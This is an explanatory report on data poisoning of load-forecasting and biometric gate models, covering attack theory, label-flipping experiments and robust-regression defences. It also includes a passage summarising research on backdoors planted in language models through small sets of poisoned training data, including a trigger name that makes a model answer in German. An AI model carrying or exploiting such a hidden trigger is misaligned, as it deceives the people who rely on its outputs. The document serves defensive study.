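# Data poisoning and compromised label feeds in forecasting and biometric systems for energy and transport

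## How forecasting and recognition systems get their data and labels

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data or labels from which a machine-learning model learns. A label is the correct answer attached to a training example, such as the electricity load that meters later recorded for an hour or the name of the person in a face image. Operators of power grids and transport networks use machine-learning models to forecast demand and traffic and to recognise people. The data for these models come from the operators' own instruments and from weather companies, wind-farm owners, market bodies, camera suppliers and travellers.

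Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, judged that AI is becoming essential to running the energy grid and keeping transport safe. But *AI for the Grid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that only 23% of grid operators told the International Energy Agency they used AI in daily operations such as load forecasting. The true share is probably higher, since an operator may not think of a neural network it has run for years as AI.

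*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) describes two machine-learning tools built by staff at the Texas grid operator, which manages about 90% of the state's load. One forecasts how much charge the state's batteries hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large flexible customers. Both produce new forecasts every hour, from two hours to a week ahead, and average the results of several models. Utilities may be adopting AI faster than they are improving their records of what it does. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities could not retrace what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did.

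### Learning from labels

Nearly all the systems in question use supervised learning. A developer collects pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x holds the inputs (temperature, hour, day of the week) and each y is the label. Training then searches for the settings θ of a function f that make the average error

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where L measures how far a prediction lies from its label. The true load appears nowhere in this formula. Only the recorded load does, and training will fit a false record as readily as a true one.

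Suppose a model has to learn a single number, the demand at 5 p.m. on a hot weekday, and L is the squared error. The value that minimizes L is the mean of the labels. If all ten labels are 50,000 MW, the model learns 50,000 MW. If someone changes two of them to 45,000 MW, the model learns 49,000 MW and will forecast 1,000 MW too little on every such afternoon until somebody retrains it on better records.

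Retraining means repeating the search with newer data. Operators need it because conditions change. Rooftop solar panels, for instance, change how much power customers draw from the grid on a sunny afternoon. Statisticians call this kind of change concept drift. The label feed is the channel that delivers new labels for retraining. It may carry meter readings, settlement data, confirmations from staff or the output of an outside labelling service.

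### One day-ahead load forecast

Load forecasting means predicting electricity demand, from minutes to years ahead. The day-ahead forecast matters most for choosing which power stations to run, because many need hours to start. Anastasio (2020), in *Short-Term Load Forecasting*, described the forecasting routine then used at PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States.

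Every hour PJM's system collected new load measurements, weather measurements and forecasts, and estimates of the output of solar panels on customers' premises. It added the season, weekday, hour and holidays. Several models then ran side by side. Neural networks learned the relation between past load and past temperature and applied it to the forecast temperature. Pattern-matching programs searched the archive for similar days, and blended models averaged the results. Operators could use their experience and judgement to change the forecasts for the current and next day before they were published.

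The forecast for the next day went out at 10:15 a.m. The day-ahead market, in which generators offer power and buyers bid for it, closed at 11:00. Generators could revise their offers between 1:30 and 2:15 p.m. PJM then ran a reliability calculation with an updated forecast to decide whether to order more power stations to be ready, and repeated it at 6:00 p.m. if the inputs had changed. A wrong forecast at this stage affects which power stations are running the next day.

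If a load forecast is too high, too many stations run or stand ready, and customers pay for unneeded fuel and capacity. If it is too low, the operator has to buy whatever can start quickly, usually at a high price, and in a severe shortage may have to cut customers off in turn. Operators worry more about errors that leave the system short. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) rates risk two days ahead, and its tiers for load cover only under-forecasting. A potential shortfall above 3,000 MW rates as high risk, and one below 1,500 MW as low. The tiers for wind and solar output cover over-forecasting, which also leaves the system short.

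The *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a consultation draft from Britain's national operator, NESO, estimates that the operator could save about £2.5 million a month by matching reserve (spare capacity that it pays to keep ready) to the uncertainty of each half-hour's forecast. It could hold 400 MW less on average and still resort less often to expensive late actions. This estimate is for the value of knowing the uncertainty better, so it gives a sense of scale but not the cost of each megawatt of forecast error.

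### The same series as question and answer

The next day, meters record the actual load. The reading for 5 p.m. is the label for that hour, the value the forecast should have given. Nobody has to annotate the data, so forecasters get their labels with almost no effort. The same reading is also an input. By evening it is part of the recent load that models use to forecast the following day, and later it joins the archive of similar days. A false reading can therefore do harm within the hour as an input and again at retraining as a label.

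It also spoils the score. Operators usually grade forecasts by MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error:

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ

where ŷ is the forecast and y the metered load. ERCOT publishes this figure by month for forecasts made three hours, six hours and a day ahead. It also publishes a backcast, for which it reruns the current models with the weather that actually occurred and compares the result with the actual load. A backcast separates the model's own error from the weather service's error. It cannot expose a false meter, because the metered load is the yardstick in both calculations. A model trained on readings that run 3% low will score well for as long as the readings stay 3% low.

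Labels can mislead a model even when nobody has tampered with them. NESO, the British operator, told a forum in June 2026 that it uses two independent methods to forecast the flow at each point where the transmission network meets a local one (*Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group*, 2026). One uses live telemetry from the companies that own the transmission lines. The other uses settlement metering from the market body Elexon, the readings that determine what market participants pay each other. Telemetry arrives almost at once, while settlement readings typically follow days to months later, after checks and corrections. A defender can compare these two separately held records of the same flow. But NESO acknowledged that it does not correct the measured flows used for training when its own control room has intervened on a local network. The label is then the flow after the intervention, and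 the model cannot distinguish the intervention's effect from ordinary customer behaviour.

### Who holds the other inputs

The Australian market operator (AEMO) forecasts load using data from many sources. Its *Load Forecasting* (2023) lists historical and live metered load, temperature and humidity, wind and solar forecasts, school holidays, public holidays and daylight saving. For the wind and solar forecasts, owners of wind and solar farms supply live measurements and report how much of their plant is available, and the procedure makes them responsible for the accuracy of both. For rooftop panels, the operator relies on measurements from selected households, which it receives through outside data services.

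A single supplier of weather data can affect every region at once. Britain's operator long bought its weather forecasts from one company, an arrangement NESO described as a critical single source of error. NESO has since begun to add other sources.

In Australia, the forecasting system runs every half-hour without manual intervention in normal conditions, but staff check each region's forecast daily for reasonableness, and AEMO reviews a forecast when its error stays above a set threshold. These checks should catch gross errors quickly, but subtler ones can last longer. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous input data, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months under its rule-based checks. The data were inputs to the program that dispatches power stations, not training data for a load forecast, and nobody suggested sabotage,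 but the episode illustrates how long a plausible wrong number can remain in a control-room database. The same review described much of ERCOT's accumulated data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

How often a model is retrained determines how soon a bad label affects it and how long the effect lasts. NYISO, New York's grid operator, combines neural networks with linear regression for each of its eleven zones and, according to an undated notice, re-estimates the models once a year, before June. A false label from July could go eleven months without affecting the model's parameters, which leaves time to find it, but its effect could then last a year. ENISA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023) describes an illustrative scenario with weekly retraining. On that schedule, a bad label would affect the model within days, but retraining could remove the effect just as fast once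 someone had cleaned the archive.

### One face-recognition gate

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) divides a biometric recognition system into four phases: development, enrolment, recognition and template update. The paper is about phones and similar devices, and its test systems are now outdated, but the same sequence fits a station gate that opens for passengers who have registered their faces.

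During development, a supplier trains a neural network on a large collection of face images, each labelled with the person's identity. The network learns to turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people do not. The passengers at the gate need not appear in the collection. The station operator normally buys the finished network and may know little about where the images came from or who labelled them.

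At enrolment, a passenger stands in front of a camera or sends in a photograph, and the network converts the image into features. The system stores these as the passenger's template for later comparisons. A clerk or an app checks an identity document and labels the template with the name on it. If this check links the template to the wrong name, the gate will consistently identify the passenger by that name.

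When the passenger next arrives, the gate computes a similarity score s between the new capture and the template and opens if s reaches a fixed threshold τ. Two errors are possible. A false accept lets in someone who is not the enrolled person, and a false reject turns the right person away. Their rates are

false accept rate = share of comparisons between different people with s ≥ τ

false reject rate = share of comparisons of the same person with s < τ

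Raising the threshold τ lowers the false accept rate but raises the false reject rate, so setting it means choosing which error to tolerate. The chance of a false match also grows with the number of comparisons. An airport gate that reads a passport compares the traveller with one photograph, while a station gate without a ticket or card may have to search everyone who has enrolled. If the false accept rate is one in a million per comparison and the comparisons are independent, a stranger's chance of matching at least one of 10,000 templates is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%.

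People's faces change as they age, grow beards or switch glasses, so some systems add newly accepted captures to the stored template, a step called template update. In a supervised update, the person must first prove their identity another way, such as with a PIN; at a gate, a member of staff could do this check. An unsupervised update relies on the match alone, so the system's own decision serves as the label. Lovisotto and colleagues noted that systems generally used the same threshold for updating as for admission, so any accepted capture could also change the template. Because the system labels its own data in this way, accepted captures can gradually corrupt the template, which is known as template poisoning. Load forecasting has no close equivalent, since the meter measures the load regardless of what the model predicted. A passport gate that reads its reference afresh from the document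 on each journey is not exposed to template poisoning, because it keeps no running template.

Wrong rejections are also more likely to be detected than wrong acceptances. A wrongly rejected passenger complains and staff can establish their identity within minutes, but if the system wrongly accepts someone, they walk through and the correct label may never be recorded.

### Where data and labels enter

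| Entry point | What it supplies | Who controls the source | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid telemetry | Recent load, as input and later as label | Grid operator and network companies | Next forecast, then retraining |
| Settlement metering | Checked load, as label | Market body and metering companies | Retraining, after days to months |
| Weather data | Past and forecast weather, as input | Weather services | Next forecast, then retraining |
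| Wind and solar data | Output and availability, as input | Plant owners and outside data services | Next forecast |
| Calendar | Holidays and clock changes, as input | Operator's staff, from public sources | Next forecast |
| Face-image collection | Images and identities for training | Supplier and its contractors | Next version of the network |
| Enrolment | First template and the name attached to it | Passenger, and whoever checks the document | First journey |
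| Accepted captures | New material for the template | Whoever stands before the camera | Next template update |

### Three attacks and three kinds of damage

Data poisoning affects a model through the data it learns from. If someone lowers the archived load for past summer afternoons and the operator retrains on that archive, the new model will forecast too little load for summer afternoons, even when every current reading is correct. To fix this, the operator must also retrain the model after restoring the archive.

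Evasion alters the input to a trained model without interfering with its training. Lovisotto and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which specially made spectacle frames caused face-recognition systems to mistake the wearer for someone else. The error stops when the wearer removes the frames.

False data injection means falsifying the measurements that a grid or traffic system receives. If false telemetry makes this evening's load look 500 MW smaller than it is, the forecast for the next hour may be too low, but accurate telemetry will soon correct it. If the operator archives the false readings and later trains a forecasting model on them, the injection becomes data poisoning, even if the attacker did not intend it.

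Damage to a model also takes different forms, and average accuracy reveals some better than others. A general loss of accuracy is the easiest to see, because the usual scores get worse as forecasts scatter more widely or a gate makes more false accepts and false rejects. A bias in a chosen direction may not show up in those scores. A forecast that runs 3% high and 3% low in alternate hours has a MAPE of 3%, and so does one that runs 3% low in every hour. The average signed error is zero for the first forecast and minus 3% for the second, whose consistent underestimates leave an operator short of power.

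A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. For example, a forecast with a 3% error in 999 hours out of 1,000 and a 20% error in the one hour when the trigger is present has a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 3.017%.

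## What theory says about how far corrupted labels can move a model

An attacker who can write to a training archive has to decide which records to change, and the best choice depends on the model that the defender will then train. Theorists therefore write data poisoning as two optimization problems, one nested in the other:

outer problem: choose altered labels y′, within a budget, to maximize G(θ′)

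inner problem: θ′ is the θ that minimizes (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), y′ᵢ)

The inner problem is ordinary training, which the defender carries out without knowing that the labels are corrupted. G measures what the attacker gains from the trained model's errors, for instance the average shortfall of the forecast on winter evenings. The budget limits how many labels the attacker may change, or by how much. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter labels, inputs or both, and the two-level form covers all three.

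Solving the outer problem exactly is infeasible for any realistic archive. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels to flip from 100, and each would require retraining the model. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) used an approximate search instead. Their attacker could change only labels but knew the training data, the features and the learning algorithm. They called this assumption unrealistic but useful for finding the worst case. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error of a linear classifier by 2.8 on tumour data, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. A defence that relabelled each example to match its nearest neighbours brought the error almost back to normal. These results are now dated, and they came from training sets of 100 examples.

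### A regression example

Load forecasts predict megawatts instead of yes or no, and with least squares the effect of false labels is easy to work out by hand. Let μ be the true average load for hours with a given temperature, weekday and time. If someone inflates a random 10% of hourly loads by 30%, the average label for those hours becomes

0.9 × μ + 0.1 × 1.3μ = 1.03μ

Least squares fits the average label, so the forecast rises by about 3% at every temperature and hour. On a 40 GW system, the error is about 1.2 GW. Collecting more data does not reduce the error if 10% of the new records are also false.

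A model that minimizes absolute instead of squared errors learns the median label, which moves much less than the mean. Suppose the true loads in similar hours scatter around 40 GW with a standard deviation of 3%. Nearly all the inflated readings then lie above the true ones, so the median of all the readings is the value that 5/9 of the true readings fall below. That value is 0.14 standard deviations above the centre, which makes the forecast about 0.4%, or 0.17 GW, too high. Inflating the same readings by 300% would move the mean ten times as far without moving the median any further. Researchers have tried robust fits of this kind on corrupted load histories.

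The median resists false labels only while they are a minority among similar hours. An attacker who concentrates false labels on a few similar hours can make them the majority there. The table assumes a true load of 40 GW, a year of 8,760 hourly records, and a model flexible enough to learn the 120 hours of the 30 coldest evenings separately.

| Hours inflated by 30% | Share of the year's records | Error of mean-based forecast | Error of median-based forecast |
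|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of all hours | 10% | 1.2 GW in every hour | 0.17 GW in every hour |
| 70 of the 120 cold-evening hours | 0.8% | 7 GW on cold evenings | About 10 GW on cold evenings |
| All 120 cold-evening hours | 1.4% | 12 GW on cold evenings | 12 GW on cold evenings |

With 70 false hours the median does worse than the mean, because it now falls among the inflated readings. An attacker who lowered the load readings instead would leave the operator short of power by similar amounts. Under ERCOT's risk tiers for its own forecasts, a 1.2 GW shortfall is low risk, and a 12 GW shortfall is four times the threshold for high risk.

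A stiffer model spreads the damage. Take a straight-line fit of load against temperature, with temperature z measured in standard deviations from its mean. If a share p of the records, all at temperature z₀, are too high by d, the forecast at temperature z shifts by

p × d × (1 + z × z₀)

If records are corrupted at random, the forecast shifts by p × d, the share of corrupted records times the size of the error. With 1% of records too high by 12 GW, the forecast is 0.12 GW too high at every temperature. If the same number of false records all sit two standard deviations below the mean temperature, the forecast at that temperature is 0.6 GW too high. The fitted line also tilts, so the forecast at two standard deviations above the mean is 0.36 GW too low, even though no summer readings were altered.

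### The bound on the malicious share

The classical limit on learning from corrupted data concerns yes/no classification. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that an algorithm can guarantee an error below e only if the malicious share β of the examples satisfies

β < e / (1 + e)

For e = 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or 4.76%. In a year of hourly records, that is 417 hours, or about 17 days.

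The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose a classifier must predict whether an hour will strain the grid, and two candidate rules agree except on two rare kinds of hour, A and B. One rule counts A as strained and B as normal, and the other does the reverse. Under either rule, the rare kind it counts as strained makes up 5% of the truly strained hours. The attacker adds records that mark the other rare kind as strained, until 21 typical "strained" records consist of 19 common hours, one A and one B. Either the A or the B record is false, but the data are the same in both cases. The attacker treats the "normal" records in the same way. No algorithm can tell the two rules apart, and a wrong guess misclassifies the full 5%. A larger archive does not help, because the ratio stays at 19 to 1 to 1.

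The theorem holds for any algorithm and any amount of data, but its other assumptions are strong. It requires the algorithm to succeed for every possible distribution of hours. Each record has the same independent chance β of coming under the attacker's control, and the attacker can replace it with anything. The attacker also knows the true rule and the state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li showed that, for a finite set of candidate rules and enough data, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest records still works whenever β is below e/4, or 1.25% here. Finding that rule may take impractically long.

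Random errors are far easier to tolerate. Kearns and Li cite earlier work by Angluin and Laird in which some families of rules remain learnable even when nearly half the labels are flipped at random. Such flips favour neither rule, so the correct rule still matches more of the labels. The random errors in the load example did harm because they were all upward.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, interpret β as the share of a large training set that an attacker can modify, which is how people usually quote the bound. But e is the share of yes/no answers that are wrong, so a 5% error is not comparable to a MAPE of 5%. In least-squares regression, limiting the share of false labels does not limit the model's error unless the size of each false label is also limited. If one hour of a 40,000 MW system enters the archive in kilowatts by mistake, the average for the whole year rises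 by about 4.6 GW. A simple range check would catch that error, so in practice an attacker is limited both by how many records they can falsify and by how large a false value can be while still looking plausible.

The assumption that chance decides which records the attacker gets also fits a database intruder badly, since an intruder can pick the coldest evenings. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how much this choice helps an attacker against algorithms that run in a reasonable time. If such an algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, choosing the records gives the attacker essentially no extra power. For one fixed distribution, the advantage can be arbitrarily large. For example, some problems can be learned at a given rate of randomly placed corruption but not at a thousandth of that rate when the attacker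 picks the records. This second result rests on a standard cryptographic assumption and on problems constructed for the proof. An operator faces one particular climate and customer base, so the fixed case is closer to its position, but the proof gives no reason to think that load forecasting is one of these problems.

### What an attacker can do with labels alone

Someone who controls settlement metering but not live telemetry may be able to change only the labels. Federated learning, in which many participants keep their own data and send updates to a shared model, helps show how much this restricts an attacker. A participant who tampers with the updates directly can send anything. One who can only falsify data is limited to updates that some data would produce, and one who can only flip labels must also work with the existing inputs.

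*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports tests of label flipping on standard sets of digit and object images, using logistic regression and a small neural network. The attacker could read the model's parameters at every round of training and choose new labels to flip each time. Altering 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable, and chosen flips generally did more harm than the same number of random ones. The paper also tests two ways of combining updates that are meant to resist outliers. Against these, label flipping did nearly as much damage as a well-known attack that falsifies the updates themselves, with corrupted shares from 5% to 45%.

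A filter for unusually large updates would probably have missed the attack, because the malicious participant's updates were on average between 0.04% and 2.8% larger than the honest ones.

The harm also depended on how many records the attacker could edit. An attacker who can edit half the archive and changes a tenth of that half alters 5% of the labels, and so does one who can edit only 5% of the archive and changes all of it. The attacker with wider access often did more harm, because a larger pool contains more labels worth flipping. A low count of altered records is therefore weak evidence that the damage is small if the intruder could have edited any record.

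These results probably overstate the danger to an ordinary load archive. An attacker who plants a false reading in last July's meter data cannot revise it after each training step without access to the training system. Papernot and colleagues describe an older comparison in which the attacker had a smaller advantage. A classifier broke down when about 40% of its labels were flipped at random, and carefully choosing which labels to flip lowered this to 30%.

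### One altered stretch in many training windows

In forecasting, a label-only attack often turns into a wider one without further effort, because the same reading serves as a label and later as an input. Developers cut a long series into overlapping training windows. Each window contains a history of L steps (L no longer stands for the loss) and the H steps that follow, which are its labels. The next window starts one step later. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, point out that an altered stretch of k steps enters

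L + H + k − 1

training windows. A window spans L + H steps. The earliest affected window has only its last step inside the altered stretch, and the latest has only its first step there. Counting the starting positions from one to the other gives the formula.

If the history, forecast horizon and altered stretch are each 12 steps long, the alteration affects 12 + 12 + 12 − 1 = 35 windows. It changes the labels in 23 of them and the history in 23, including 11 where it changes both. A day-ahead model that reads a week of hourly loads has L = 168 and H = 24, so a single false reading enters 192 windows, about 2.2% of those in a year.

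That figure overstates the attack's strength. The false reading is one of 192 values in each window, and it makes up only about one in 8,760 of all the label values. The overlap mainly increases the amount of data lost in cleanup. A defender who discards every window affected by 20 scattered false readings could lose more than 40% of the year's training windows, so correcting the readings is much better than deleting the windows. The overlap also breaks the assumption of independent errors behind the malicious-share bound, and β depends on whether one counts readings or windows. Obioma and colleagues also prove that a backdoor must leave a trace in the labels, at least for models trained on squared error.

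### Does clean data dilute poison?

In the regression example, if the operator doubles the archive by adding correct records from the same kinds of hour, the false share falls from 10% to 5% and the forecast error falls from 1.2 GW to 0.6 GW. The new records must come from the right hours, because correct summer readings will not fix a flexible model's errors on cold evenings.

The evidence on backdoors is mixed. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who almost eliminated one kind of poisoning by taking a quarter of the data from a clean source. It also cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean text surrounded them.

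Clarke and colleagues then showed that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of corrupted data. They instructed a copy of a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the same small model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that an uninstructed copy had written for other users. After training on both sets, the model responded in German to 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and still responded in English to prompts that did not mention him.

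Their experiment with an image classifier is closer to a corrupted label feed. The researchers put a small mark on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They trained the classifier on these and on correct images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they later put the mark on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier read only 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correct, unmarked images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised this to 60.5%, so clean data spread the backdoor to digits the researchers had not poisoned. Adding the same number of correct images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the share from 9.8% to 6.2%. The classifier read marked images of 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, with or without the added clean data.

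The explanation that Clarke and colleagues offer is a confusion between two possible causes. In the poisoned examples the trigger always appears together with the ordinary task, such as continuing a list of numbers. Training tends to attribute the odd behaviour to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, so the trigger alone has little effect. Clean examples show the same task without the odd behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. In their simplified regression model, the share of the behaviour that carries over to new prompts with the trigger is

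1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where P and N are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists blaming the task and the trigger. With the authors' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with P = 5,000, the share is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. With unrelated data it stays at 3%.

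The effect has limits. The language model needed about 500 poisoned examples, even with 100,000 clean ones, and the researchers controlled the whole training set. The experiments covered two small language models and one digit classifier, but no forecaster. Still, the finding undermines the natural safety check of training a trial model on each supplier's labels separately. An operator who does this might find nothing wrong with any delivery, although the combined archive contains a backdoor.

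### What worst-case theory cannot tell an operator

The theorem gives the share of false labels at which it becomes impossible to guarantee a given error in the worst case. For a 5% error, that share is 4.76%. An operator with 4% false labels can still exceed a 5% error, and one with 6% may stay within it. Real load follows temperature and the working day in ways that engineers know from other evidence, so an attacker may find no pair of rival explanations that fit the archive equally well.

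The theory also covers a single algorithm trained on a single archive, whereas operators average several models. Averaging helps if the models make different mistakes, but if five models are trained on the same load data and every load is recorded as 3% too high, their average forecast will also be 3% too high. No theorem gives the probability that someone gains write access to the meter data, or that an operator notices an odd forecast.

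An operator that checks some of its labels against a second record has to consider where false labels would do the most harm. In the cold-evening example, checking 200 randomly chosen hours would miss all 70 false hours about one time in five, while checking ten hours drawn at random from the 120 on the coldest evenings would miss all 70 about one time in 10,000.

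## Experiments on corrupted demand histories

In the simplest experiments on corrupted load records, researchers choose at random which records to falsify. Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, used load data from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2012, which many later researchers have reused. They multiplied randomly chosen values by random factors and trained four types of model on the corrupted data. Each model then forecast a full year of loads from actual temperatures, so errors in weather forecasts did not affect the results.

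Support vector regression held up best. It ignores errors inside a narrow band and counts larger ones in proportion to their size instead of squaring them, so a very wrong label distorts the fit less. Multiple linear regression was a close second, and a neural network came third. Fuzzy interaction regression, which fits ranges instead of single coefficients, came last. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts once the corruption was heavy. The 2018 neural network is now outdated, but linear regression is still used, including in NYISO's forecasts for New York.

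### Errors at each level of corruption

In *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with two of the four types and published the errors in detail. They trained on the hourly system load of 2005 and 2006 and tested on the clean load of 2007. The simulated attacker could write to the load archive but knew nothing about the model. In each run, they picked a share of the hours at random and raised each load by a percentage drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 25%, 50% or 75% and a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The table gives the MAPE, averaged over ten runs.

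| Share of hours altered | Linear regression, +25% | +50% | +75% | Support vector regression, +25% | +50% | +75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 17.4% | 27.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 22.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| 60% | 13.3% | 27.4% | 42.3% | 7.7% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| 70% | 15.2% | 32.5% | 48.6% | 9.1% | 19.8% | 38.5% |
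| 80% | 17.9% | 37.2% | 57.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% | 51.9% |
| 90% | 19.8% | 42.0% | 64.2% | 15.8% | 37.3% | 60.7% |

The models used only the calendar, a long-term trend and the temperature as inputs. Because past load was not an input, the attack changed only the labels. A day-ahead model that also uses the previous day's load would be exposed through its inputs as well, which this design cannot measure.

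For linear regression, the results follow the theoretical rule that the forecast shifts by the share of false records times their average error. With 70% of hours raised by 50% on average, the rule gives a shift of 35%, and the measured error was 32.5%. Every measured error for linear regression in the table is lower than the rule's figure, by no more than four percentage points. If the clean model's forecasts were already about 2% too low in 2007, that would explain most of the gap, because the attack would first have to cancel that bias. Support vector regression did far better than linear regression in these runs, which is hard to reconcile with the close ranking of 2018.

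The direction of the changes affected the error more than the amount of data altered. When the researchers changed 70% of the hours by between −90% and +90%, with increases and decreases equally likely, the error of linear regression rose only from 5.2% to 6.9%. When they kept the same spread but made every change an increase, from zero to 180%, the error rose to 60%.

The design is a weak model of a careful intruder, because anyone who looked at the archive would see the damage. Even at the mildest setting in the +50% columns, with 40% of hours altered, the recorded load of the whole system would be more than double its true value for an hour and a half on an average day. A basic range check would catch most of those readings. An intruder would also do better to concentrate on cold evenings than to choose hours at random. The experiment is more informative about gross corruption, such as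 a botched data import, than about sabotage.

### Corruption chosen to survive a filter

In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) searched for the changes to the training data that would do the most damage while an outlier detector checked the records, rather than corrupting the data at random. Such a search normally requires retraining the model after every trial change, but for linear regression they used a formula that gives the new model directly. They then used the solution for linear regression to attack other models, including neural networks. On the 2012 competition data, the attack corrupted the forecasting models despite the detector.

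The formula requires the training data or a close copy of it, so the method suits an insider or an intruder who has already read the archive. The method overcame an automatic filter, but an operator who knows the system, or a second set of meters, would be a different test. Both the models and the filters have also changed since 2019.

Yue, Hong and Wang (2019), in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*, warned that a coordinated attack can make outlier detection ineffective. A detector compares each reading with others that should resemble it. If the attacker has altered most of those too, the false reading looks normal and the remaining true ones look like outliers.

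### Fits that discount suspicious readings

A forecaster can reduce the influence of false readings during training instead of removing them beforehand. Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) tested this approach in *Robust regression models for load forecasting*, using regression that minimizes absolute errors. They also tested iteratively reweighted least squares, which repeatedly fits the data and lowers the weight of readings far from the fit.

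The 2022 model goes a step further. It begins with an absolute-error fit and measures how far each reading lies from it. It then gives each reading the weight

weight = exp(−|r − m| / s)

where r is the reading's distance from the first fit, m is the median of all these distances, and s is the median of |r − m|. A reading at the typical distance has a weight of 1, and a reading ten times s beyond it has a weight of about 0.00005. A support vector regression then learns from the weighted readings. The table shows the MAPE of all three methods under the same attack, with loads raised by 50% on average.

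| Share of hours altered | Reweighted least squares | Absolute-error regression | Weighted support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 21.9% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 29.2% | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| 80% | 35.3% | 31.2% | 19.3% |
| 90% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 32.1% |

With 70% of hours altered, ordinary linear regression had an error of 32.5%, so the weighted model removed most of the damage. Some methods could still work when most of the labels were false because the researchers simulated the attack with a bell curve so wide that about one altered reading in six came out lower than the truth. With 60% of hours altered, roughly 10% of the readings were below the true value, 40% were true and 50% were above. The median was then at the edge of the true readings, which is about where absolute-error regression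 began to fail.

An attacker who falsifies more consistently removes this protection. In another set of runs, Luo and colleagues still altered 70% of the hours and raised them by 50% on average, but halved the scatter of the individual changes. The weighted model's error rose from 9.6% to 28.3%, nearly as high as the 32.4% of ordinary linear regression. When the false readings are consistent, the first fit follows them, and the weighting then reduces the influence of the unaltered readings. Real attackers have no reason to scatter their changes as widely as the simulation did, so the results in the middle rows of the table are probably too favourable.

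On clean data, the robust weighted model was only slightly less accurate than linear regression. Its error was 5.38% against 5.22% for the system total, and it averaged 7.06% against 7.00% across 18 individual zones. Ordinary support vector regression did worse, with an average of 8.40%. All the models performed poorly on two other zones. In one of them, every method had an error of between 139% and 164% without any attack, more than twice the worst result of any simulated attack on the system total.

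Other researchers have focused on how to set the cut-off between suspicious and ordinary readings. In *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, Jiao, Tang and colleagues give less weight to readings whose errors exceed a chosen percentile. On the competition data, a well-chosen percentile gave much lower errors than the classic version of the method when the attack was large. But the forecaster has to choose the percentile without knowing how much of the archive is false. *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks* (2023) describes a method that discards the most suspicious readings and uses the data to set how many. Methods that set the cut-off from the data generally did much better than those with a fixed one.

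Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, addressed two weaknesses of the older methods. Absolute-error regression is slow on large archives, and methods that delete suspicious readings can permanently remove correct ones if the first fit is poor.

Song and Wang's model splits the gap r between each reading and the forecast into ordinary error and corruption. If r is smaller than a threshold t, all of it counts as ordinary error. If r is larger, only t²/r counts as ordinary error and the rest as corruption. A reading with a gap of 10t therefore has an ordinary error of only t/10, but it stays in the data and can regain its influence if the fit moves towards it. In their tests on simulated data, the method was more robust and faster than several competitors. In a case study on real load data, it made forecasts substantially more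 robust to simulated attacks.

The method assumes that every corruption is larger than any ordinary error, and the older methods also work best when false readings stand out. Forecast errors of around 5% are normal in the competition data, so a meter that runs 3% low, possibly because of fraud, would look like ordinary error. Reweighting a single archive cannot correct a small error that all its readings share, because the archive contains no accurate readings to compare them with.

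### Shared models trained by households

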